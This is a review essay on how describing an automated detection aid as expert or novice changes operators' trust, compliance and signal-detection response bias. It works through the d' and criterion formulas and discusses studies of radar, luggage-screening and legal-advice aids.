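# Expert and novice labels on automated aids: effects on trust, response bias and false alarms

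## What expert and novice labels are, and how their effects are measured

An automated aid examines the same case as a human operator, such as an X-ray of a suitcase, a radar image or a medical scan, and advises whether a target is present. The operator makes the final decision. Before first using an aid, operators often hear from a colleague or a briefing who built it and how well it performs. An expertise label (some papers write "pedigree") is a description of this kind that presents an aid as expert or as novice while its actual accuracy stays the same. Researchers test whether the label alone changes how much operators trust the aid, how readily they report a target, and how often they report one that is not there.

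In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009), university students played the role of military inspectors. On each trial, they saw a simulated radar image for one second. The image contained visual noise and might also contain an enemy soldier, tank or Humvee. Enemy targets always faced left, and friendly objects faced right. On some trials, the detection system then displayed a message that a target could be present, with a red bar showing its system confidence, the stated probability of a target, as 25%, 50% or 75%. On others, it gave no advice. The students clicked "Yes, Target Present" or "No, Target Not Present", rated their decision and the aid, and then learned whether they were right, gaining or losing one point.

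Beforehand, some operators read about CONTRAST DETECTOR, which was said to come from a small technical college in the Midwest and to have a limited database of weapons and test results below the military standard. Others read about SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR, which was said to come from the nation's top military research firm, set the standard in testing and already be in use in the Middle East. The two systems performed identically. Spain had twenty readers compare the texts for language and length, and rewrote the passage on technology after it scored poorly, so that neither description would read better than the other. But the novice text describes the system's algorithms as "relatively ineffective", which concerns accuracy as well as reputation. Operators who believed this had a reason to discount the aid, so a difference between the two groups would not necessarily show that an impressive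 name had swayed them.

In experimental psychology, a label like this is called a moderator because it changes how strongly another variable, the aid's advice, affects the operator's answer. Suppose operators answer "present" on 50% of images when they get no advice. When the aid advises that a target is present, the figure rises to 60% among operators who think the aid is a novice and to 70% among those who think it is an expert. The advice raises the figure by ten points in one group and twenty in the other, and the moderating effect is the difference between those increases. If the expert group had answered "present" on 60% of images without advice, instead of 50%, the advice would have raised the figure by ten points in both groups. The label would then have made operators more likely to say "present" in general, without changing how much the advice affected them.

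The label's effect may depend on image quality, meaning how much noise, blur or concealment makes the target hard to see. When the operator can see little in the image, they have to rely almost entirely on the aid's advice, and Spain expected the aid's reputation to matter most then.

### Trust, compliance and reliance

Trust is the operator's attitude towards the aid. In the review *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. Many later papers adopt this definition. Researchers measure trust by asking operators about it. Spain asked "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?" after each aided trial, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave a twelve-item questionnaire before the task and after each session.

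Operators can follow an aid's advice in two ways, called compliance and reliance. Compliance is answering "target present" when the aid advises that a target is present. Reliance is answering "target absent" when the aid advises that there is none. Meyer drew this distinction for warning systems in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), separating acting on an alarm from staying calm when there is none. Either can change without the other. Spain cites work by Rice in which an aid that reports targets where there are none mainly affects compliance, while an aid that misses real targets mainly affects reliance.

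A study can measure both compliance and reliance only if its aid sometimes advises "present" and sometimes "absent". In one such study, described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, and the aid displayed either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Spain's system always indicated that a target could be there and varied only its confidence, so that experiment can measure compliance but not reliance. Other authors use "reliance" much more loosely, for any dependence on automation. In *How Can I Trust You?*, which concerns automated driving, it includes leaving the system switched on and watching the road less.

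Trust and behaviour need to be measured separately, though many researchers have measured only one and inferred the other. Lee and See explain why, using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or may trust it but trust their own eyes more.

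There is fairly broad evidence of a gap between how much people say they trust an aid and how much they depend on it. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that correlated trust and dependence in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In the experiment in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people depended on the aid more when its reliability rose and less when it fell, but their trust ratings did not change. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists more cases in which trust ratings and behaviour diverged, but also cites work by Yu and colleagues in which the two were closely related.

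A low correlation between trust and compliance across people means that the more trusting individuals are not reliably the more compliant ones. A label could still raise a group's average on both measures, but testing this requires an experiment that records both.

Inferring trust from behaviour is no safer, because an operator who agrees with the aid may have seen the target independently. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, notes that compliance and reliance are already part of the task and that recording them hardly disturbs the operator. But compliance can be the same for very different operators. For example, an aid might advise "present" on 100 images, half of which contain a real target. An operator with perfect eyesight who ignores the aid would answer "present" 50 times. An operator who never looks at the screen and tosses a coin would also answer "present"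 about 50 times. Both would show about 50% compliance, so the measure would not distinguish the excellent operator from the one who is guessing.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory sorts an operator's answers into four outcomes. If there is a target, answering "present" is a hit and answering "absent" is a miss. If there is no target, answering "present" is a false alarm and answering "absent" is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of target images on which the operator answers "present". The false alarm rate, F, is the same share among target-free images. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F are enough to give the rates of all four outcomes.

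The theory then supposes that every image gives the operator an impression of some strength, which can be plotted on a line from "surely nothing" on the left to "surely a target" on the right. Impressions from target-free images vary in strength, since a rock may look like a tank, and they form a bell curve. Impressions from target images form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. When targets are hard to see, the two curves overlap, and an impression in the overlap could have come from either kind of image. The operator has to choose a cutoff and answer "present" to every impression to the right of it.

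The distance between the peaks of the two curves and the position of the cutoff can both vary. The distance is called sensitivity, or d' (pronounced "d prime"), and measures how well the operator tells target images from target-free ones. The position of the cutoff is called response bias, or the criterion c, and measures how ready the operator is to say "present".

Neither the curves nor the cutoff is visible, but the hit and false alarm rates give them away. The function z turns a proportion into a distance on a standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the peak of the target-free curve at 0, the peak of the target curve at d' and the cutoff at k, with the standard deviation of the curves as the unit. The share of the target-free curve beyond the cutoff is F, which makes z(F) equal to −k. The share of the target curve beyond it is H, which makes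 z(H) equal to d' − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion measures how far the cutoff lies from the midpoint between the peaks, which is k − d'/2. Substituting the two expressions above gives:

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

Benk and Miller (2026) use these formulas in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. A c of zero puts the cutoff midway. A negative c is liberal, meaning the operator accepts weaker evidence and has more hits and more false alarms. A positive c is conservative and reduces both.

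Here are two invented operators, each of whom sees 100 target images and 100 target-free ones.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 69 | 84 |
| Misses | 31 | 16 |
| False alarms | 31 | 50 |
| Correct rejections | 69 | 50 |
| z(H) | 0.496 | 0.994 |
| z(F) | −0.496 | 0.000 |
| d' | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.50 |

Operator B is no better than operator A at telling targets from non-targets, but B has a lower cutoff for reporting a target. B therefore finds fifteen more targets and raises nineteen more false alarms. Hits alone would make B look better, while overall accuracy is nearly the same, at 69% for A and 67% for B. An expertise label could plausibly shift an operator's cutoff from A's to B's, and only the two measures together would reveal the change. Whether B's cutoff is worse depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is.

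Benk and Miller found this pattern in a test of AI advice on word puzzles: people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say "present", although their accuracy and d' did not differ reliably from those of people without AI. Their numbers also illustrate a trap in the vocabulary. Recommendations lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34, a liberal shift, but from a baseline of 1.16, so these people remained conservative in absolute terms. A shift towards "present" and a negative c are different findings. (When Benk and Miller write of experts and novices, they mean the people at the keyboard and not the aid.)

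The formulas assume that the two curves have equal width. Also, z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1, so if an operator catches every target, d' cannot be computed without a correction. Small numbers of trials make this worse. At the 25% confidence level, Spain's operators saw only six target images per session, and one answer changes a hit rate based on six images by 17 percentage points.

### Two meanings of "false alarm"

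Some recent papers on AI advice keep the formulas for d' and c but define hits and false alarms differently. Based on an earlier proposal by Langer and colleagues, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. Here d' measures how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and a negative c indicates a general tendency to accept what the AI recommends.

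The two schemes can classify the same answer in opposite ways. If an image contains a target, the aid advises "absent" and the operator agrees, the answer is a miss in a target detection study but a false alarm for Berger and colleagues. If the image contains no target, the aid advises "absent" and the operator answers "present", the answer is a false alarm in the detection study, but Berger and colleagues would count it as a failure to follow correct advice. The schemes coincide only when the aid always advises "present", because then the advice is wrong for every image without a target. Even then, it is hard to call a message wrong when it gives a 25% chance of a target and there is none.

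From here on, "false alarm" means only that the operator answered "present" when there was no target. If the aid reports a target that is not there, that counts as an error by the aid.

### Why a label might work

Psychologists have offered three accounts of how a description alone could change what an operator does. Their predictions are fairly similar for the first few trials but differ once the aid has made mistakes.

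Lee and See hold that people can come to trust something by reasoning about its performance, by feeling, or by analogy. Analogy takes less effort than reasoning. A person places the aid in a category and trusts it as they would others in that category, just as people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. Reputation and gossip work in a similar way. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which an alarm's errors slowed people's responses, but a rumour that it rarely misfired counteracted the slowing. Spain applies the idea to expertise labels. Before any errors, operators should trust the expert aid more and comply with it more. After errors, Lee and See expect trust that rests only on a category to be fragile, because the assurance that came with the category no longer holds. Operators then have only the aid's record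 to judge by, and since the expert and novice aids have identical records, trust and compliance in the two groups should converge.

Lee and See caution that laboratory results may not carry over to real workplaces, because judgments by analogy grow out of long experience with people and procedures. This applies to every experiment of this type, since a paragraph that a student reads minutes before the task is a weak substitute for a reputation.

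The perfect automation schema is the expectation that automation does not err, an idea Spain credits to Dzindolet and colleagues. In their theory, operators compare how reliable they believe the aid to be with how reliable they believe themselves to be, and depend on the aid if they judge it more reliable. Someone who expects perfection notices and remembers each error, underestimates the aid, and may abandon it even when it would do better than they do. An expert label should strengthen this expectation, so the expert aid should start with more trust, as in the account from analogy, but lose it faster. It may end up less trusted than the novice aid, which people expect to make mistakes.

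This forecast depends on more than high expectations, though. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that divides the schema into high expectations and "all-or-none" beliefs that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two parts correlated only weakly, and only the all-or-none beliefs predicted a loss of trust after errors. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, similarly divide the schema into high initial expectations and low forgiveness after failure. A flattering description clearly raises expectations, but it is much less obvious that it makes people unforgiving. If it does not, the predicted steep fall in trust has no clear cause.

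Dzindolet and colleagues discuss Mosier and Skitka's "authority hypothesis", that people follow a computer because they take it to be the expert. If that is right, people already treat an unlabelled aid as something of an expert. A gap between expert and novice groups might then come mostly from the novice label lowering trust, rather than the expert label raising it. Researchers would need to include an unlabelled aid in the experiment to find out.

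The third account comes from research on persuasion. In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are motivated and feel able to judge a message take the central route and weigh its content. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as the presumed expertise of the adviser. Dijkstra applied the model to computer advice in 1999. In that experiment, which Spain summarises, people judging law cases relied too heavily on an "expert" system that was always wrong. The experiment had no novice system for comparison, so it cannot show that the word "expert" was responsible.

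On this view, before the aid makes any errors, the label should matter most to operators who are not really examining the image. After errors, its influence depends on whether operators notice them. Without feedback, an inattentive operator could go on following an expert aid indefinitely. Spain's trials gave feedback after every answer, so even a careless operator could work out when the aid had misled them, and the label's influence should weaken. When the image is poor, even a motivated operator cannot weigh the evidence and has only the peripheral route, so the label should matter more than when the target is easy to see.

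## How a belief about the aid should move the operator's criterion

Signal detection theory can quantify a label's effect, which the three accounts of why a label might work do not do. The theory specifies the best cutoff for an operator who holds a given belief about the aid's accuracy. Operators do not calculate this cutoff, but researchers can compare it with the ones they actually use.

### The best cutoff without advice

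Suppose an operator without an aid looks at an image and forms an impression of some strength. The likelihood ratio of that impression is the height of the target curve at that strength divided by the height of the target-free curve. A ratio of 3 means target images produce such impressions three times as often as target-free images. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a target is present equal the odds before looking multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the base rate is p, the odds before looking are p to 1 − p.

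Next come the payoffs. If there is a target, answering "present" instead of "absent" gains the difference in value between a hit and a miss. If there is none, it loses the difference in value between a correct rejection and a false alarm. The operator should answer "present" when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. The two are equal when the likelihood ratio reaches

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × U

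Here (1 − p)/p is the odds against a target, and U is the payoff ratio, the loss divided by the gain. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) and *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) both start from this formula. Spain's scoring, with one point gained or lost, makes U equal to 1. With these payoffs and targets in half the images, β* is also 1, and the operator should answer "present" whenever the impression is more typical of an image with a target than of an image without one. If only one image in ten contains a target, β* rises to 9.

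To turn β* into a criterion, measure position on the line from the midpoint between the two peaks, so that the peaks lie at −d'/2 and +d'/2. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a point x is then e raised to the power d'x. At the cutoff, x is c, and taking logarithms gives ln(β) = c × d'. Therefore:

c* = ln(β*) / d'

Because of the division by d', the cutoff has to move further to reach a new β* when the curves are closer together. A small move is enough when the curves lie far apart, since the likelihood ratio changes steeply along the line, but the cutoff has to move much further when they nearly coincide and the ratio hardly changes from one impression to the next.

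### What the advice changes

Suppose the operator now hears from an aid before answering. In the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, the operator keeps two cutoffs, one for use after "present" advice and one for use after "absent" advice. The ideal operator finds each of them by replacing the base rate in the formula with the probability of a target given that advice. Write H_aid for the aid's hit rate and F_aid for its false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem then gives:

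β* after "present" = U × [(1 − p) / p] × [F_aid / H_aid]

β* after "absent" = U × [(1 − p) / p] × [(1 − F_aid) / (1 − H_aid)]

In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, operator and aid both have a d' of 1, targets are as common as non-targets, and the penalty for a false alarm is half that for a miss. Without an aid, the best cutoff is −0.69, because misses carry the larger penalty. With an aid, the best cutoff drops to about −1.32 after an alert and rises to 0.31 when the aid gives no alert.

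These formulas do not include who built the aid. An ideal operator who knew the aid's true hit and false alarm rates would behave the same way whether it came from a top military firm or a small college. A label can therefore matter only by changing what the operator believes those rates to be. If the aid displays its own probability of a target, as Spain's did, the label makes no difference to an operator who takes that figure at face value.

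Suppose, then, that an expert label does raise the believed accuracy. It might make the operator think that the aid misses fewer targets, or that it reports fewer targets that are not there. Either belief lowers F_aid/H_aid and raises (1 − F_aid)/(1 − H_aid). The operator should therefore become more liberal after "present" advice and more conservative after "absent" advice. (The exception is an operator who takes "expert" to mean that the aid is quicker to report anything suspicious, which would raise both believed rates.)

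### A worked example with good and poor images

In a hypothetical example, half the images contain a target, the payoffs are equal, and the aid has just advised "present". One operator has read an expert label and believes the aid has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. Another has read a novice label and believes the rates are 0.6 and 0.4. The first operator's β* is 0.1/0.9, with a logarithm of −2.20, and the second's is 0.4/0.6, with a logarithm of −0.41. Dividing the logarithm by d' gives each operator's criterion, which together with d' determines the operator's false alarm rate.

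| Operator's d' | c*, expert label | c*, novice label | Gap in c* | False alarms, expert label | False alarms, novice label | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.73 | −0.14 | 0.60 | 22% | 9% | 14 points |
| 2 | −1.10 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 54% | 21% | 33 points |
| 1 | −2.20 | −0.41 | 1.79 | 96% | 46% | 49 points |
| 0.5 | −4.39 | −0.81 | 3.58 | 100% | 71% | 29 points |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures. The false alarm rates cover only target-free images on which the aid advised "present".)

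The gap in criterion is 1.79 divided by d', so it doubles each time d' halves. This is a formal reason to expect the label to matter more when the image is poor, even without assuming that operators think lazily or use surface cues. An operator who can see little should rely more on the advice, and therefore on beliefs about the adviser.

The gap in false alarms, by contrast, grows as the image gets worse, reaches about 50 points at a d' of 1.1, and then shrinks. At a d' of 0.5, the operator with the expert aid already answers "present" to practically everything the aid flags and can hardly add more false alarms, while those of the operator with the novice aid are still rising. If neither operator could see anything in the image, both would copy the aid, since even the novice aid is right more often than not. A researcher who compared only false alarm rates on moderately and extremely poor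 images could therefore conclude that the label had less effect on the extremely poor ones, even though the operators' criteria were further apart.

The criterion is also hard to measure at that extreme. Suppose an operator sees 25 images with a target and 25 without, and answers "present" to all of them. A common correction for hit and false-alarm rates of 100% adds half an answer to each of the four outcomes. With that correction, the most liberal criterion an experiment of this size can record is −2.07. It could not record a c of −4.39, so the measured gap would be much smaller than the true one.

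Meyer and Kuchar write that the ideal difference between the cutoffs after "present" and "absent" advice depends only on the aid, and not on how well the operator sees. That is true when the cutoffs are measured in ln(β), but in units of c the same difference gets larger as d' falls. Two researchers with identical data could therefore disagree about whether image quality changes the label's effect if one analysed ln(β) and the other c.

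If the aid gives both "present" and "absent" advice, the operator's overall false alarm rate can hide the label's effect entirely. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* gives this overall rate as an average of the rates after each kind of advice, weighted by how often the aid gives that advice on target-free images. Suppose that the aid in the example above wrongly reports a target on 25% of target-free images, whatever its label. At a d' of 2, the operator with the expert aid raises false alarms on 54% of target-free images after "present" advice and 2% after "absent" advice, compared with 21% and 11% for the operator with the novice aid. The expert label therefore more than doubles false alarms after "present" advice, but the overall rates are almost the same, at about 15% with the expert aid and 14% with the novice aid. Spain's aid never advised "absent", so in that experiment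 such an offset could arise only if operators took the aid's silence as a sign that there was no target.

The prediction about image quality also assumes that noise in the image makes the task harder for the operator but not for the aid. Operators may not share this assumption, since they might reasonably suppose that a blurred picture is hard for the software too. If the operator with the expert aid thought that its rates changed from 0.9 and 0.1 on clear images to 0.7 and 0.3 on poor ones, while the novice's stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, the gap in c* would be 0.44 at a d' of 1. That is half the gap at a d' of 2 on clear images, so the predicted interaction would reverse. Meyer and Kuchar also assume that the operator's impression and the aid's advice are unrelated once one knows whether a target is there, though they think this is often false because both work from similar information.

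### Sluggish beta

People usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, which researchers call "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list examples from visual inspection, the reading of dental X-rays, quality control and military target detection, in which people adjusted too little to the base rate or the payoffs. Larger recent experiments have found the same pattern. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, about 200 people took part in each of five conditions that gave them a reason to shift their criterion. In all five, they shifted it, but not far enough to earn the most they could.

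Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues (2025), in *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, varied both the base rate and the visibility of the image. They flashed a striped patch for 50 milliseconds at one of seven contrast levels, and people sorted it into one of two categories by its tilt. In different blocks, one category made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the patches, and participants knew this. Both autistic and non-autistic participants shifted their criterion too little, and the shortfall grew as the contrast dropped. This would happen if people shifted by a fairly steady amount, since the ideal shift grows without limit as d' approaches zero. Participants were given a base rate rather than advice from an aid, but the same formula applies to both.

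People also shift their criteria too little in response to aids, except when the aid is worthless. In one experiment that Meyer and Kuchar review, people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether it was likely. Their criteria after the two cues differed by less than they should have. In two others, people ran a simulated production process with a red or green warning light. They gave more weight to a more informative light, though generally still too little. But they kept responding to a light that was unrelated to the state of the system. People seem to underrate good aids and overrate worthless ones, so they might keep following an aid labeled a novice even if they fully believed the label.

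In another condition of the listening experiment, the cue was highly valid, and participants seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound was still the better source of information. The formulas above assume that the operator's d' is fixed and only the cutoff moves. An expert label that led people to look less carefully would also lower d', adding misses as well as false alarms.

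Meyer and Kuchar measure this kind of behaviour by dividing the actual difference in ln(β) between the two cutoffs by the ideal difference. They call this ratio trust, though it describes what people do and not how they feel about the aid. At a ratio of 1, operator and aid together perform as well as they can. Their joint performance approaches that of the operator alone as the ratio falls towards 0, and that of the aid alone as the ratio rises far above 1.

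Even at the ideal ratio, the benefit is often modest. If operator and aid both have a d' of 1, the best they can reach together is about 1.3. If the aid has a d' of 2, the pair can reach 2.06, hardly better than the aid alone. Errors in the ratio are harmful mainly when the two differ a lot in ability. Giving a weak aid too much weight can pull performance below what the operator would have managed alone, but giving it too little does not. With a strong aid, giving too little weight is the more harmful error. An undeserved expert label could therefore reduce accuracy when the aid is weak, and an undeserved novice label could do so when it is strong.

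### How far aided performance falls below the ideal

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) gives the most detailed figures. Across three experiments, 108 people looked at squares of random blue and orange dots, mixed 52 to 48, and decided which colour was more common. In one block of 100 trials they worked alone, and in another they first saw the judgment of an aid with a d' of 3. The experimenters told them that the aid was right 93% of the time, which is far more information than a label gives, and gave them feedback after every answer.

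With orange as the target, an aid of this quality gives a β* of 0.07/0.93 after "orange" advice, which has a logarithm of −2.59. For participants with an unaided d' of a little over 2, the ideal criteria were −1.19 after "orange" and 1.19 after "blue". Bartlett and McCarley estimated actual criteria of −0.54 and 0.60 from the participants' answers. Participants had moved their cutoffs in the right direction, but slightly less than half as far as they should have.

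The aid raised participants' d' by 0.54 on average, but their d' was still 0.69 below what they would have reached with the ideal pair of cutoffs. It was also 0.29 below what they would have reached with a much cruder policy, which leaves every decision to either the participant or the aid, whichever has the higher d'. For a typical participant that was the aid, so most people would have done better by copying it every time.

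In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence. Used well, these numbers could have raised performance above the best possible with plain advice. They made no detectable difference, as d' rose by 0.48 and 0.58 with the numbers and by 0.55 without them. The way the evidence is presented does not seem to be the obstacle. In the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), Bartlett reports trying raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and performance remained highly inefficient with all of them.

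People used the aid even less efficiently when the images were more realistic. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched coloured X-rays of luggage for a knife, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared their performance with several models of how two judges might combine their opinions. It most closely matched the least efficient model, in which the operator defers to the aid with a probability of 50%. This held in three experiments that varied when the advice appeared, how certain people could be about what the target looked like, and how common knives were. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports a similar result for people deciding whether two faces match.

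Differences in the aid's real accuracy also affect people's decisions less than they should. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) describes an experiment in which people worked with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not. But compared with ideal use, people used the 60% aid almost perfectly and the better ones very inefficiently. They were nearly ideal with the 60% aid because they neglected its advice as usual, which is close to the right policy when the advice is nearly worthless.

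*Leaving money on the table* (2025) extends this to task difficulty and is the most direct test of the reasoning behind the worked example. In the experiment, 127 people performed a detection task with and without an aid, and the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between groups. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In both cases, people did not increase their dependence on the aid enough. Similarly, Douer and Meyer found in two classification experiments that people who discriminated poorly gave too little weight to a system that was much better than they were.

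These results generally shrink the predicted effect of a label, though it can grow when the images are very poor. Suppose that the two operators in the worked example move their criteria only half as far as they should, roughly as the people judging coloured dots did. The gap in false alarms between the expert and novice labels then falls from 33 points to 14 at a d' of 2, and from 49 to 34 at a d' of 1. At a d' of 0.5, it rises from 29 to 41, because the false-alarm rate of the operator with the expert aid is no longer at its ceiling. Operators who shift too little would therefore show the largest label effect on the poorest images. This calculation assumes that people move their criteria by the same fraction of the ideal shift as the image gets worse. Fazioli and colleagues and *Leaving money on the table* both give reasons to doubt that. If people instead shift by about the same amount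 however poor the image is, the gap in criterion between the labels would hardly widen.

It is also unclear whether people shift a cutoff. They might instead judge for themselves on some trials and copy the aid on the rest, which would also produce different criteria after "present" and "absent" advice. Bartlett and McCarley could not separate the two explanations statistically. They leaned towards shifting cutoffs because the copying model fitted only if people's rates of copying were spread evenly from never to always, which they found implausible. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) later tested both explanations with numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. According to the preprint, *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), the best fit was a mixture in which people sometimes shifted their cutoff too little and sometimes deferred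 to the aid.

The effect of a label depends on whether operators shift their criterion or copy the aid's advice. Operators who copy might follow "present" advice on 50% of trials if the aid is an expert and on 20% if it is a novice, and decide without bias on the rest. At a d' of 2, their false alarm rate after "present" advice would be 25 points higher with the expert label than with the novice label. At a d' of 0.5, the difference would be only 18 points, because on poor images these operators would have made many of those false alarms without the advice. The difference in criterion between the labels would also narrow slightly, from 0.46 to 0.42. With this strategy, poor images would strengthen the label's effect only if they also made operators copy the expert more often.

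## Human and automated advisers described as experts or novices

A label can shift an operator's criterion only if the operator believes it. Experiments on advice from computers suggest that people often believe such labels, at least until they see the computer make mistakes. In one luggage-screening experiment, an aid presented as an expert had an initial advantage over one presented as a novice, but had less influence by the end.

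### Law cases and a system that was always wrong

In the 1980s and 1990s, an "expert system" was a program that applied rules taken from human specialists to individual cases. The name described a type of software but also sounded flattering. Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, studied why people sometimes accept such advice when it is wrong. Participants read three law cases and decided on a sentence for each suspect, using an attorney's notes and an expert system. The notes always contained the correct sentence, and the system was always wrong.

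In *Whom Do We Trust?* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023), 36 of the 71 participants agreed with the system in every case, and the overall rate of agreement was 79%. If that rate is a share of all decisions, the 35 people who disagreed at least once still agreed with the system in about 57% of their cases.

The people who always agreed with the system reported less mental effort, remembered less about the cases and found them easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system, which fits the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model. But this comparison groups people by their own choices, and someone with little interest in the cases might have accepted the first plausible answer from any source. The study also had no novice system for comparison.

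An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the advice's source. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, in *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), showed 84 people advice that supposedly came from either an expert system or a human adviser. Given the same argument, people judged expert systems to be more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice came from an expert system and was written as the if-then rules such programs use. In the later study, then, the people who always agreed with the wrong system may have found the law cases easy because its advice made them look easy, rather than agreeing because they already found them easy. The earlier experiment did not compare an expert computer with a novice one.

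Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite Dijkstra's work as evidence that people still prefer a computer's advice after seeing it err. That reading seems too strong for the law cases because, as Spain describes the experiment, participants did not know that the system was wrong, although they could have worked it out by reading the attorney's notes carefully. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens to an expert's influence once people recognise its errors.

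### Luggage screening with expert and novice advisers

Madhavan and Wiegmann added the missing novice condition in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction with Decision Support Systems* (2007). Participants screened luggage in 200 simulated trials with help from an adviser, and had to stop any bag that contained contraband. The groups differed in whether the adviser was a human or an automated aid, whether it was described as an expert or a novice, and whether its advice was right 70% or 90% of the time.

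According to Spain, whose dissertation committee included Madhavan, participants trusted the expert adviser more than the novice. When the automated aid was 70% reliable, the label also affected compliance and reliance. Participants complied more with the expert aid at first, but the difference faded as they learned how accurate the aid was, and by the end they complied more with the novice.

Participants' estimates of the aid's reliability showed a similar reversal. They thought the expert aid was more reliable than the novice aid when both were 90% reliable, but less reliable when both were 70% reliable.

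Madhavan's earlier doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (2005), describes in its abstract a luggage-screening study with the same three variables. The thesis and the article probably report the same experiment, so their agreement does not count as a replication. The abstract also compares automated aids with human advisers. Participants depended more on novice automated aids than on novice humans. But when expert automated aids made errors, participants' compliance and reliance fell significantly compared with those of people advised by expert humans.

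Neither Spain's summary nor the abstract gives the number of participants, the text of the descriptions, or any figures for hits, false alarms, d' or c, so they show the direction of the differences but not their size. Spain also does not say whether the novice aid's lead at the end was statistically significant by itself, so that lead could be smaller and less certain than the word "reversal" suggests.

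Without the text, it is unclear whether the novice description gave participants a direct reason to doubt the aid's accuracy, as the one in Spain's radar experiment did.

The lack of false alarm rates is a bigger problem, because the compliance measure pools responses to bags that contain contraband with responses to bags that do not. If participants complied less with the expert aid on both kinds of bag, the expert label would have reduced both false alarms and hits by the end of the task. If they had instead become better at spotting the aid's wrong alerts, only false alarms would have fallen.

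An overall reliability of 70% also doesn't show which errors the aid made. Suppose 40 of the 200 bags contain contraband. If an aid found all 40 but wrongly reported contraband in 60 clean bags, its "present" advice would be right only 40% of the time and its "absent" advice would always be right. If another aid missed 30 of the 40 and wrongly reported contraband in 30 clean bags, its "present" advice would be right 25% of the time and its "absent" advice 81% of the time. Both aids are 70% reliable, but an operator who learned from experience would come to treat them differently. *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* describes wrong alerts as mainly a nuisance that can lead people to ignore later ones, whereas a miss could let an explosive through.

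### Disappointed expectations or ordinary learning

Spain interprets the expert aid's decline as a rapid breakdown of the perfect automation schema. On this account, errors caused a larger decline for the expert aid than for the novice aid because participants had expected the expert aid to make fewer.

A simpler explanation, described in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, is that people revise their first impression of an aid as they watch it work. On this view, the expert label does not itself make people penalize errors more.

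In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, which Spain also reviews, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for sixty trials, controlling the pumps and heaters themselves or leaving them to automation. One pump periodically malfunctioned, and participants rated their trust after every trial. Trust fell in proportion to the size of the fault and took time to recover after severe faults. Expertise labels played no part in this, so a loss of trust after errors does not by itself show that a label has backfired.

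Learning easily explains why the early difference between the expert and novice aids faded. It has more trouble with the reversal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one operator starts out believing that the expert aid is right 90% of the time, and another believes that the novice aid is right 60% of the time. Each holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen the aid work on 20 trials, with 18 correct answers from the expert and 12 from the novice. They then update it by counting:

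believed reliability = (initial correct answers + observed correct answers) / (20 + number of trials)

If both aids are right 70% of the time, operators estimate the expert's accuracy at 80% and the novice's at 65% after 20 trials. After 200 trials, the estimates are 72% and 69%. The gap shrinks but does not reverse, except during brief runs of luck, because the expert estimate approaches 70% from above and the novice estimate from below.

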